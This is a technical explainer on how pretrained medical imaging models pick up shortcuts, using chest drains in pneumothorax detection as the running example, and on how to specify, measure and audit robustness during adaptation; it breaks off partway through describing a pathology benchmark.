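# Building resistance to spurious correlations into the adaptation of pretrained medical models

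## Shortcuts in medical models and what adaptation means

Developers seldom train a medical AI model from scratch. They take a pretrained model (also called a foundation model), which was trained on broad data so that others could reuse it for many tasks, and adapt it to one clinical question, such as whether a chest radiograph shows a collapsed lung or whether a tissue slide contains tumour. Adaptation uses labelled cases from real clinics, where disease can correlate with how patients are treated, imaged and recruited. Patients treated for a collapsed lung have tubes in their chests, very ill patients are X-rayed in bed on portable machines, and a cancer centre contributes more cancers than a district hospital does. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation instead of on the disease itself. A model that uses one can score well, but it fails on patients who don't fit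 the correlation.

### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

A much-cited medical shortcut involves pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. An archive of radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" may therefore come largely from patients already diagnosed and treated. On radiographs taken after treatment, the tube appears as a long, sharp-edged line that is much easier to see than the faint edge of a partly collapsed lung.

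*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon et al., 2020) measured this effect in a DenseNet-121, a standard image network of the period. Another researcher had trained the network on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed were often the ones without drains. He then labelled the test set for drains, and the team scored the two kinds of pneumothorax separately by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easy cases.

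The network did worst on the patients who most needed it. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a drained one is already being treated.

The drain may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, and radiologists often miss them, as the same paper concedes. A network that could not see drains would presumably find them harder to detect too. Also, not every pneumothorax detector shows the gap. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings, including the drain. For simple pneumothorax (the kind that does not push the heart and windpipe aside), its AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without drains. The team's explanation is that a model with a separate label for the drain is less likely to confuse it with the disease. The evidence for this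 explanation is thin. The system did worst, at 0.968, on patients not imaged upright, the only subgroup tested that had no label of its own in training, but pneumothorax is harder to see in those patients anyway. The test included only 65 simple pneumothoraces without drains, the cases came from the same population as the training data, and most of the team worked for the vendor. Still, the result is good evidence that the drain shortcut is avoidable.

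The link between drain and disease also varies from place to place. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites an earlier data set in which about half of the pneumothorax images showed drains, against the 80% above, and excludes every image with a drain from its own data. Drains also appear without pneumothorax. In *Interpleural location of chest drain on ultrasound excludes pneumothorax*, ultrasound after 106 drainages showed the lung fully expanded in 80, often with the tube still in place. Doctors also drain fluid from around the lung, as they did for the 247 critically ill patients in *Small Drainage Volumes of Pleural Effusions Are Associated with Complications*. A hospital therefore sees all four combinations of drain and disease, in proportions that depend on the ward and on when the X-rays were taken.

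### Encoders, heads and degrees of adaptation

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, the representation. The classification head turns that list into a prediction, often by nothing more than a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the representation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The encoder comes from pretraining, and adaptation adds the head and may also change the encoder.

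The lightest form of adaptation freezes the encoder, leaving all its weights unchanged, and trains a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on the representation. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, falls between the two. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have rank 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The saving can be larger across a whole network. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 705 studies, describes a CT experiment in which rank-four LoRA trained about 68,000 parameters and full fine-tuning trained 62 million.

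Definitions of "adaptation" differ. Phuntsho and colleagues exclude a plain probe on fixed features because it leaves the pretrained model unchanged. For studying shortcuts, it is more useful to count any change made after pretraining to fit the model to a task, because a head can learn a shortcut even when the pretrained model stays fixed.

Whatever the method updates, the usual training objective is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ labelled cases, ERM looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss:

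$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It has no term for drains, and each case counts once, whatever kind of patient it came from.

ERM tends to produce calibrated models, meaning that their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom the model gives a 70% risk, about 70% should have the disease. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of patients, which matters a good deal when a cue such as the drain is involved.

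### Four groups of patients

An invented example shows why ordinary training favours relying on the drain. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and that 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it have a drain. The true sign, the edge of the collapsed lung, is hard to see. The model reads it correctly 80% of the time, and among patients with the same disease status, this accuracy doesn't depend on whether they have a drain. Disease status and the presence of a drain split the patients into four groups. A classifier that uses only the drain compares as follows with one that uses only the true sign.

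| Group | Patients | Correct, by drain | Correct, by sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, drain | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| Ill, no drain | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Well, drain | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Well, no drain | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

The drain rule is right 90% of the time and the sign rule is right 80% of the time. But the drain rule misses every ill patient who has no drain, while the sign rule is 80% accurate in all four groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy in the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the drain rule and 80% for the sign rule. The first and last rows of the table are the aligned cases, where the cue predicts the right label, and the middle two are the misaligned cases, where it predicts the wrong one.

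A model with access to both features can estimate probabilities better than either rule alone. By Bayes' rule, a drain multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and its absence divides them by 9, while the sign multiplies them by 4 and its absence divides them by 4. The best possible predictor therefore gives a 97% risk to a patient with both drain and sign, 69% to a patient with the drain only, 31% with the sign only, and 3% with neither. But at a 50% threshold, the decision always follows the drain, whether or not the sign is present, so no classifier built on these two features can exceed 90% accuracy, and only the drain rule reaches it.

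This predictor is perfectly calibrated on the patients it came from. Its overall AUROC is 0.95, but its AUROC among the misaligned cases is zero, because every ill patient without a drain scores below every well patient with one. At a hospital where drains are equally common in ill and well patients, a patient with a drain and no sign still gets a predicted risk of 69%, though the true risk is 20%. A patient with the sign and no drain gets 31%, though the true risk is 80%.

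Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe the general problem using two losses. ERM minimises the average loss across groups, weighted by group size, whereas the worst-group loss is the highest average loss in any single group. In the example, the misaligned groups hold a tenth of the patients, so failing on all of them lowers overall accuracy by ten points, but relying on the drain adds twice that by improving predictions for everyone else. The drain gives higher overall accuracy than the sign only while it agrees with the disease more often than the sign does.

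A routine test would not reveal any of this, because developers usually test on a random part of their data, which has the same mix of drains as the rest. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list this practice among the causes of undetected shortcuts. It helps explain why the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues examined in 2021 seemed reliable until they were tested on films from other hospitals.

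### Correlation and shortcut, encoding and reliance

The literature uses several names for the problem, often loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data, in which the label correlates with a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If two models were trained on the same 900 aligned and 100 misaligned patients and only one used the drain, only that model would have a shortcut, even though the spurious correlation was in the training data for both.

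Some spurious correlations exist in the world at large, and others come from how the data were collected. The correlation between chest drains and pneumothorax has both sources. Doctors treat pneumothorax with drains, so the correlation would survive perfect sampling, and an archive full of follow-up X-rays strengthens it. Better data collection can remove only this added part. On a ward of treated patients, a drain is real evidence of pneumothorax, which is part of why ignoring it can make a model less accurate.

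A similar distinction applies inside the model. A cue is encoded if it can be read from the representation. The model relies on it if changing the cue changes the prediction. Suppose the model has a linear head with weights $w$, and adding a drain to an image shifts its representation by a vector $u$. The drain is encoded if $u$ is reliably different from zero. The model's reliance on the drain is $w \cdot u$, the resulting change in the log-odds of disease. This can be zero even when $u$ is large, because the head may give no weight to that direction. In the four-group example, adding a drain multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 81.

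Evidence for encoding is easy to get. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained a separate drain detector on a labelled subset, for 30 minutes on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in the held-out images and classified 97.1% of those images correctly. Drains are therefore easy to learn, at least in that collection, but this result doesn't show whether any given pneumothorax model uses them.

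People often confuse encoding a cue with relying on it, in both directions. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that being able to decode scanner, hospital or demographic group from a representation does not demonstrate a shortcut. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same argument about neural networks in general, and recommends removing or altering the information and observing the effect downstream. For the drain, that would mean erasing the tube from a film, leaving the lung as it is, and comparing the predictions before and after. The converse error is to assume that a robust model no longer encodes the cue, when it may still encode the cue without relying on it at all. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer of a network cannot make a cue harder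 to decode, but can change how much that cue contributes to the output.

### Why pretraining does not remove the problem

Large encoders are pretrained on far more images than any hospital could label, so their features probably distinguish lungs from chest drains. This makes a shortcut possible, because a head trained on those features can base its predictions on the drains instead of the lungs.

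The loss determines how the head uses them. In the four-group example, a predictor that uses only the sign has an average cross-entropy of 0.50, and one that also uses the drain has 0.25. Training that minimises average loss will therefore use the drain whenever it can. A better encoder helps only partly. If it raised the accuracy of the sign from 80% to 95%, the sign would get a larger weight and would determine the prediction when the two disagree, but the weight on the drain would not change, because the drain would still carry the same independent evidence about the label. The drain would become worthless only if the model never misread the sign.

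Other factors also push real networks towards shortcuts. According to the Darmstadt survey, ERM tends towards whichever feature is simpler to learn or less noisy, and the drain in the example is wrong half as often as the sign. Very large networks can also memorise the few exceptions, so they have less need to learn the harder feature. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations* describes experiments in which, when several features predicted the label equally well, trained networks favoured the one that was easiest to decode before training. By analogy, adaptation would favour the feature that is easiest to decode from the pretrained encoder, though this is an inference from networks that started untrained.

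Kina and Petersen (2026) ran a direct test in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. From CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs, they built a training set in which 75% of the cases with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the cases without it had none. They then used ordinary ERM to train small heads on two frozen medical encoders, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. On aligned test cases, where drain and pneumothorax were both present or both absent, the AUROC was 0.893 for MedSigLIP and 0.898 for MedImageInsight. On misaligned cases it was 0.568 and 0.642, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also updated every weight of a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs, which reached 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones. A value that far below 0.5 means that the network usually gave a higher pneumothorax score to a patient with only a drain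 than to a patient with only a pneumothorax.

Frozen medical encoders reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not eliminate it. The comparison does not show whether freezing or better pretraining was responsible, because the DenseNet differed in both. The test set had only 100 images, and most of the drain labels came from a classifier with an AUROC of only 0.84 on a check of 60 films. The drop from aligned to misaligned cases is large enough to be credible despite these limitations.

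According to their documentation, neither encoder had CheXpert in its pretraining data. Kina and Petersen built the correlation into the 2,307 training images, and the heads learned to use it from those images. Pretraining on other chest X-rays may already have linked chest drains to pneumothorax to some degree, and a developer who receives a finished encoder can seldom find out. But much of the harmful association comes from the task data, which the developer adapting the model chooses or can at least inspect.

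The developer of the pretrained model is badly placed to build in this resistance, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, and at pretraining there is no task yet. An encoder that discarded information about chest drains would be safer for detecting pneumothorax, where the drain is a shortcut, but useless for checking whether tubes are in the right position. The person who adapts the model is the first to know which features should count, and also decides how to weight the groups, what the loss penalises and how much of the encoder may change.

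## Writing down what the adapted model must withstand

Before adapting a pretrained model, a developer has to decide which changes in the input the model should withstand and how much performance it may lose under each. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording these decisions in a robustness specification, a list of scenarios to test for a particular task. Each scenario specifies a mechanism that degrades or shifts the input and the performance measure to preserve when that happens. For a pneumothorax detector, the mechanism might be a move to an emergency department where few patients have drains yet, and the measure might be the share of pneumothoraces the model detects.

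Current practice falls well short of this. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For 33.3%, the evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets. Developers had tested only 9.8% on data from external sites, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. (The percentages fit a sample of 51 models, so 9.8% would be five models.) Consistency across datasets is weak evidence because developers rarely know how the datasets are related. A model that relies on drains would do equally well on two archives of treated patients.

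### Which scenarios to test

No list can cover every possible change to an input. Xian and colleagues borrow a solution from software engineering, where testers with limited time run the most important test cases first. For medical models, they would prioritise the kinds of degradation expected in the clinic, such as common scanner artefacts, typing errors in a prompt or a different mix of patients.

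Much of the research on robustness works differently. It sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of a change $\delta$ and looks for the change within that limit that hurts the model most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

For images, the size of a change usually means the Euclidean distance between pixel values, and for text it can mean the number of edits. Limiting size is attractive because a proof can cover every change inside the limit, including ones nobody thought of. But Xian and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that these changes resemble real ones. For example, a chest drain is more conspicuous than the edge of a collapsed lung, so a limit large enough to allow adding a drain would probably also allow erasing the lung edge, which would make the correct answer unclear.

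A test based on priorities would add or erase the drain directly. It covers only the cues its writers know about, so they need to revise their list when an audit finds a new one.

Xian and colleagues give two sample specifications, one for a pharmacy chatbot and one for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. The MRI specification covers scanners from the four largest vendors, variations in contrast and resolution, common imaging artefacts, and requests unrelated to MRI. It also allows the assistant to refuse poor-quality images. Neither sample includes a performance measure or a pass mark, which make up half of what the proposal calls for, so two developers could satisfy the MRI list with very different models.

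### Nuisance or clinical information

Some variables are hard to place on such a list because they carry both artefact and clinical information. A portable X-ray machine gives images a particular look, but doctors also use it for patients too ill to stand. Hospitals differ in equipment and labelling habits, and in the diseases they see. A patient's sex affects the shape of the chest on a radiograph and can affect how a disease presents. A drain adds a bright line to the film, but it also lets the lung re-expand, which changes the collapse the model should detect.

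It is therefore more useful to ask by which causal routes the variable affects the image, and which of those routes may influence the prediction. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) examine this for sex in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* A model that ignored every effect of sex would have to treat a woman's radiograph as if her torso, tissue, organ sizes and signs of disease were typical of a man's. A developer might instead want the model to ignore only some of these effects. Petersen and colleagues consider this feasible, but they knew of no one who had done it in medical imaging, partly because it requires a correct and complete causal diagram. The choice is easier for drains, because the model should ignore the tube itself but respond to the state of the lung, including any changes the drain has caused.

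Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $C$ be the cue, and let $x(c)$ be the input that would have resulted if the cue had taken the value $c$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

$$f\big(x(c)\big) = f\big(x(c')\big) \quad \text{for all values } c, c'$$

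An archive almost never contains both versions of an image, so nobody can check this condition directly on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues instead derived statistical patterns that any invariant predictor must show, and found that the pattern depends on the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease produces the signs in the image. When the label causes the input in this way, the prediction must be independent of the cue among patients with the same label:

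$$f(X) \perp C \mid Y$$

This is conditional invariance. Total invariance, $f(X) \perp C$, requires the predictions to have the same distribution with and without the cue, without conditioning on who is ill. It is the right pattern for some problems where the input causes the label, such as predicting from a product review's text whether readers will find it helpful.

Total invariance makes little sense for drains. In the invented example with four groups of patients, 90% of those with a drain had a pneumothorax, against 10% of those without one. The rule that used only the true sign ignored the drain, yet it classified 74% of patients with a drain as ill and 26% of those without one, because more of the patients with a drain were ill. It violates total invariance but satisfies conditional invariance. Even a perfect classifier would violate total invariance. Petersen and colleagues cite a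 theorem showing that, under total invariance, the error rates with and without the cue must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. In the example that difference is 80 percentage points, and the two sets of patients are equally large, so no totally invariant classifier could exceed 60% accuracy.

Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support the distinction. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict review scores from text in which they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a spurious signal. They then switched the signal in each review and counted how often the prediction changed. A penalty for violating conditional invariance reduced this to 1.4% of reviews. A penalty for violating total invariance reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty lowered accuracy. In another test with the same causal direction, the total penalty made the model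 more sensitive to the spurious signal than it was with no penalty. The data were not medical, but the models were pretrained and then adapted, and the label caused the input, as in diagnosis.

Invariance helps when the model is used where the cue and the disease are linked differently. For problems with this causal direction, Veitch and colleagues proved that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training population is also the best invariant predictor on any other population with the same causal structure and the same proportion of ill patients. A predictor that is not invariant may do better, because the invariant one discards every feature that the cue affects, including features that would help everywhere. One such feature is a partly re-expanded lung, which both the disease and the drain affect.

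Conditional invariance can also be too strict. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so undrained cases tend to be subtler, and a good model should be less sure of them. Conditional invariance requires the same spread of scores for drained and undrained cases. Petersen and colleagues show that forcing this match can give patients from different groups the same representation even when their severity differs. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much when a common cause links the cue to the real signs of disease. Equal scores also conflict with calibration in each group. A better specification would set a minimum performance for each group and limit how much the score can change when only the drain is added or removed.

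Removing every difference between sites can remove useful information, because scanner, site and protocol can interact with how visible a lesion is, how common the disease is and how people label it. Phuntsho and colleagues call this general danger over-alignment. Their review includes an experiment on outlining cell nuclei in tissue images, in which the effect of a consistency penalty depended on which prompts it compared. Requiring consistent outlines across related prompts raised the overlap with the correct outline from 0.777 to 0.794. Requiring consistency across all pairs of prompts gave 0.774, slightly below the result without the penalty.

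In *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify by experiment which of twelve clinical variables were nuisances for a pretrained encoder that they fine-tuned to grade prostate cancer. For each variable, they trained the model again with a penalty that made the variable harder to decode from the representation. They took a rise in AUROC as a sign that the variable was a nuisance and a fall as a sign that it carried useful information. On test scans from the same London hospital as the training scans, the unpenalised model had an AUROC of 0.676. Suppressing age raised this by 0.012, and suppressing alcohol use raised it by 0.014. Suppressing prostate volume lowered it by 0.076, and suppressing PSA, a blood marker of prostate disease, lowered it by 0.019. All four changes had the same direction in 576 patients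 from an earlier study, although the change for age was not statistically significant there.

A drop in performance after suppressing a variable does not prove that the variable is useful, because suppressing a genuine shortcut also lowers performance wherever the correlation still holds. In the four-group example, a model that stopped using the drain would fall from 90% to 80% accuracy, so this test would count the drain as useful information. A rise is also weak evidence that a variable is a nuisance, because the penalty may simply have reduced overfitting. Ten of the twelve suppressions raised AUROC at the home hospital, including suppression of the radiologists' own suspicion score, which is hardly a nuisance. In the 576 outside patients, suppressing a two-level version of that score lowered AUROC by 0.028. The test is more trustworthy on a population where the variable and the disease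 are linked differently, but even there it cannot replace a judgement about what the model is for.

Chest drains show why the model's purpose matters. The link between drains and pneumothorax holds in many hospitals, so a purely statistical criterion might allow the model to use it. But if the model is meant to bring untreated patients to a radiologist's attention sooner, relying on drains moves already treated patients to the front of the queue.

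### What each target measures and hides

For diagnostic models, Xian and colleagues recommend reporting either the disparity between subgroups or the accuracy in the worst one, and they consider worst-case measures more useful where errors are dangerous. If $a_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$, these two measures are

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g a_g - \min_g a_g$$

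Kina and Petersen use a different target to choose between versions of a model. They take the AUROC among aligned cases, $R_{\text{al}}$, and among misaligned cases, $R_{\text{mis}}$, and compute the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2\,R_{\text{al}}\,R_{\text{mis}}}{R_{\text{al}} + R_{\text{mis}}}$$

Their fully fine-tuned DenseNet scores 0.995 on one group and 0.226 on the other, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.368. The ordinary average, 0.61, would hide the failure on the second group. They prefer the harmonic mean to the worst-group figure because it takes all the data into account while still penalising gains in one group at the other's expense.

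The remaining candidate measures reliance directly. For each of $n$ images, the tester makes one version with the cue and one without it, and averages the change in predicted probability:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| f(x_i(1)) - f(x_i(0)) \big|$$

A companion measure is the share of images on which the decision flips. Applying four simple classifiers to the 1,000 invented patients shows how these targets differ.

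| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) | Harmonic mean | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the drain | 90% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Uses only the true sign | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Calls everyone well | 50% | 0% | 100 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Tosses one coin per patient | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

The coin toss has no gap between groups and never responds to the drain, so a specification with only those two targets would accept a useless model. A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it served best. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, but it depends on the decision threshold, and because it is measured on a single group, often the smallest, it can vary a good deal by chance. It also can't reveal poor performance in a group that the developer didn't define.

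A less obvious weakness of the harmonic mean is that it leaves out comparisons between patients who both have drains. One of its two AUROCs compares ill patients who have a drain with well patients who don't, and the other compares ill patients without a drain with well patients who have one. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to ill patients without a drain, 0.6 to well patients with one, 0.5 to ill patients with one and 0.4 to well patients without one. Both AUROCs and their harmonic mean are then 1, yet among patients with drains, the model ranks every well patient above every ill one. The harmonic mean also doesn't show which AUROC is higher. After one of the corrections that Kina and Petersen tried, a head on the frozen MedImageInsight encoder scored 0.773 on aligned cases and 0.890 on misaligned ones. Its harmonic mean of 0.828 was the best in their CheXpert experiments, but the higher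 misaligned figure suggests that the correction overshot and the model had begun to count a drain as evidence against disease.

The change in prediction comes closest to the definition of counterfactual invariance, and it doesn't require assuming that drained and undrained cases are equally difficult. For the best possible predictor in the four-group example, which uses both drain and sign, $\Delta$ is 0.67. This measure is difficult to use mainly because the images must be edited. If erasing a tube leaves a smudge, the model may respond to the smudge, and if the edit also alters the lung edge, the model should respond. An average can also hide a few large changes, so it helps to report how often predictions flip as well. None of these targets is sufficient alone, so a specification needs both a minimum performance in each group and a limit on the effect of the cue.

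### A specification for a pneumothorax classifier

The following specification is for a model that helps decide which radiographs a radiologist should read first. Its numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own by weighing the harm of a missed pneumothorax against the harm of a false alarm.

| Item | Requirement (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Use | Flag possible pneumothorax on frontal chest radiographs of adults, so that a radiologist reads those films sooner |
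| Test data | Films from at least two hospitals that supplied no training data, with pneumothorax and drains labelled by radiologists |
| Decision threshold | The developer sets one threshold for all patients before the test |
| Priority 1: ill, no drain | The model flags at least 85% |
| Priority 2: well, drain | The model clears at least 80% |
| Priority 3: ill with a drain, and well without one | The model is right for at least 80% of each group |
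| Priority 4: same film, with only the tube added or erased | Predicted probability changes by at most 0.05 on average, and the decision flips on at most 3% of films |
| Priority 5: each hospital, scanner maker, patient position and sex | The model flags at least 80% of ill patients and clears at least 80% of well ones in every category; score distributions may differ |
| Confidence | The one-sided 95% confidence bound, not just the measured value, must meet each limit |
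| Rejection | Reject the model if it misses any limit under priorities 1 to 4, or if the test has too few cases to tell. A miss under priority 5 rules out use in that category |
| Revision | Add any cue that the audit uncovers before anyone opens the test data |

The table leaves out overall accuracy because a good average could offset failures to detect the condition in untreated patients. The priorities are ordered for the model's intended use, and a model for checking whether a treated lung has re-expanded would need a different order. The specification names its test data because, as Petersen and colleagues observe, an invariance measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

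The confidence rule makes the limits stricter than they look. A model that flags 90 of 100 undrained pneumothoraces has a lower confidence bound of about 84%, so it would miss the 85% limit and need a larger test to pass at the same detection rate. A model must meet every limit under priorities 1 to 4, so adding limits does not make it easier for a bad model to pass. If a model's true performance falls short of any one limit, its chance of passing is at most about 5%. However, adding limits gives good models more chances to fail by bad luck.

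### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published its main recommendations on this subject in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It defines AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way, and warns that models may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. That description covers the drain shortcut. The agency recommends using representative data and evaluating performance across subgroups. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the validation data should come from different sites than the training data, and the manufacturer should plan the subgroup analysis in advance.

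A developer also has to use the word "validation" carefully. In machine learning, it often means tuning a model during development. The FDA reserves it for objective evidence that the finished device meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks manufacturers not to use it for tuning.

These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA marks the document as a draft not for implementation. The agency put the final version on its second-tier list of guidance topics for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA (2026) was still collecting public comments this autumn on a discussion paper about generative models, such as those that draft radiology reports.

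Guidance on updating a model after authorisation is more developed. A manufacturer can describe its intended changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make them without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued a further version in August 2025, which Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* summarises. The planned changes could include retraining a classification head for a new hospital. A robustness specification would fit well in such a plan, because the manufacturer could commit to running the same tests, with the same limits, after every update.

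Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which Xian and colleagues say include medical AI. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Xian and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected the article to apply from August 2026. The date for medical devices may be later, because the Act as passed in 2024 set a later date for AI in products that already need outside certification, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed further delays.

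Neither authority sets a specific target. The phrase "as resilient as possible" does not specify a measure, a group or an acceptable drop in performance. The FDA plans to base each device's testing requirements on its risk, and its example subgroups are defined by healthcare setting, input device, sex and age. A manufacturer could report results for all of these subgroups without separating patients with drains from those without.

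## Checking the pretrained model and the training data for shortcuts

Once a robustness specification exists, a developer can check for shortcuts before choosing how to adapt the model. The developer first tabulates labels against cues in the training data to see which correlations a model could learn, then checks whether a classification head could read each cue from the pretrained encoder's representation. Last, the developer tests whether the predictions of a trial model, usually a quick linear probe, depend on the cue. Each check takes more work than the one before, and only the last can establish that a model uses a shortcut.

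### Tabulating labels against recorded cues

Medical images usually come with some record of the scanner, the hospital and the patient's position. For each of these cues, the developer counts the cases in every combination of cue and label. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, summarise such a table with a statistic called Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M \,\min(r-1,\; c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

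Here $M$ is the number of cases, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of labels and cue values. $O$ is the observed count in a cell, and $E$ is the count expected if cue and label were independent. V ranges from 0 for independence to 1 for the strongest possible association. In the invented example of 1,000 patients with and without drains, $E$ is 250 in every cell, so $\chi^2$ is 640 and V is 0.8.

V can be misleadingly low when the disease is rare. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest films from two makes of X-ray machine. In the paper's training set, 219 of 34,439 films from Philips machines show a pneumothorax, against 29 of 34,683 from Imaging Dynamics machines. The disease is nearly eight times as common on the Philips films, yet V is only 0.05.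 Checking the prevalence for each value of the cue as well as V is therefore safer. The paper's table also shows that the PadChest test set contains only four pneumothoraces from Imaging Dynamics machines, too few for a useful test.

### Reading the cue from the representation

A developer can test whether an encoder encodes a cue by freezing the encoder and training a small classifier to predict the cue from the representation. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six models that had learned by matching chest films to text such as radiology reports, a method known as CLIP. Two-dimensional plots of the representations showed no clear pattern by sex, race or age, but simple classifiers could often recover all three. The result can depend on the choice of classifier. For the model MedCLIP, a linear probe predicted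 the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.59, while a small neural network reached 0.94.

A cue can therefore be present even when a plot shows no clusters and a linear probe fails to find it. The linear result is still useful to a developer who plans to train only a linear head, because that head will have the same limits. But if the developer also fine-tunes the encoder, the head could become able to use whatever the neural network found.

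Most encoders will encode most cues, so checking only whether a cue is present does little to help choose between them. It is more informative to measure how strongly a cue shapes the representation, as a public pathology benchmark called PathoROB does for differences between hospitals. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which gives each hospital's slides a recognisable look. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) introduced the benchmark, which has about 100,000 small image patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as cancer types and tissue types. The team balanced classes and centres within each dataset so that neither would predict the other. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, a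 patch's hospital could be predicted from the representations of 20 pathology models with 88–98% accuracy.

PathoROB's main measure is the robustness index. For each patch, the tester finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in the representation, leaving out patches from the same slide. Only two kinds of neighbour count. SO neighbours have the same class but come from another centre, so their closeness must reflect biology. OS neighbours have another class but come from the same centre, so their closeness must reflect the hospital. The index adds up both kinds over all patches:

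$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{\text{SO}}{\text{SO} + \text{OS}}$$

Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten nearest neighbours: five tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B, one normal patch from A and one normal patch from B. SO is 3 and OS is 1, so this patch alone would give an index of 0.75. If another tumour patch from A has seven tumour patches and three normal patches as neighbours, all from A, it adds 0 to SO and 3 to OS, and the index for the two patches together is 3/7, or 0.43. A tumour patch whose neighbours are all tumour patches from its own hospital would not affect the index.

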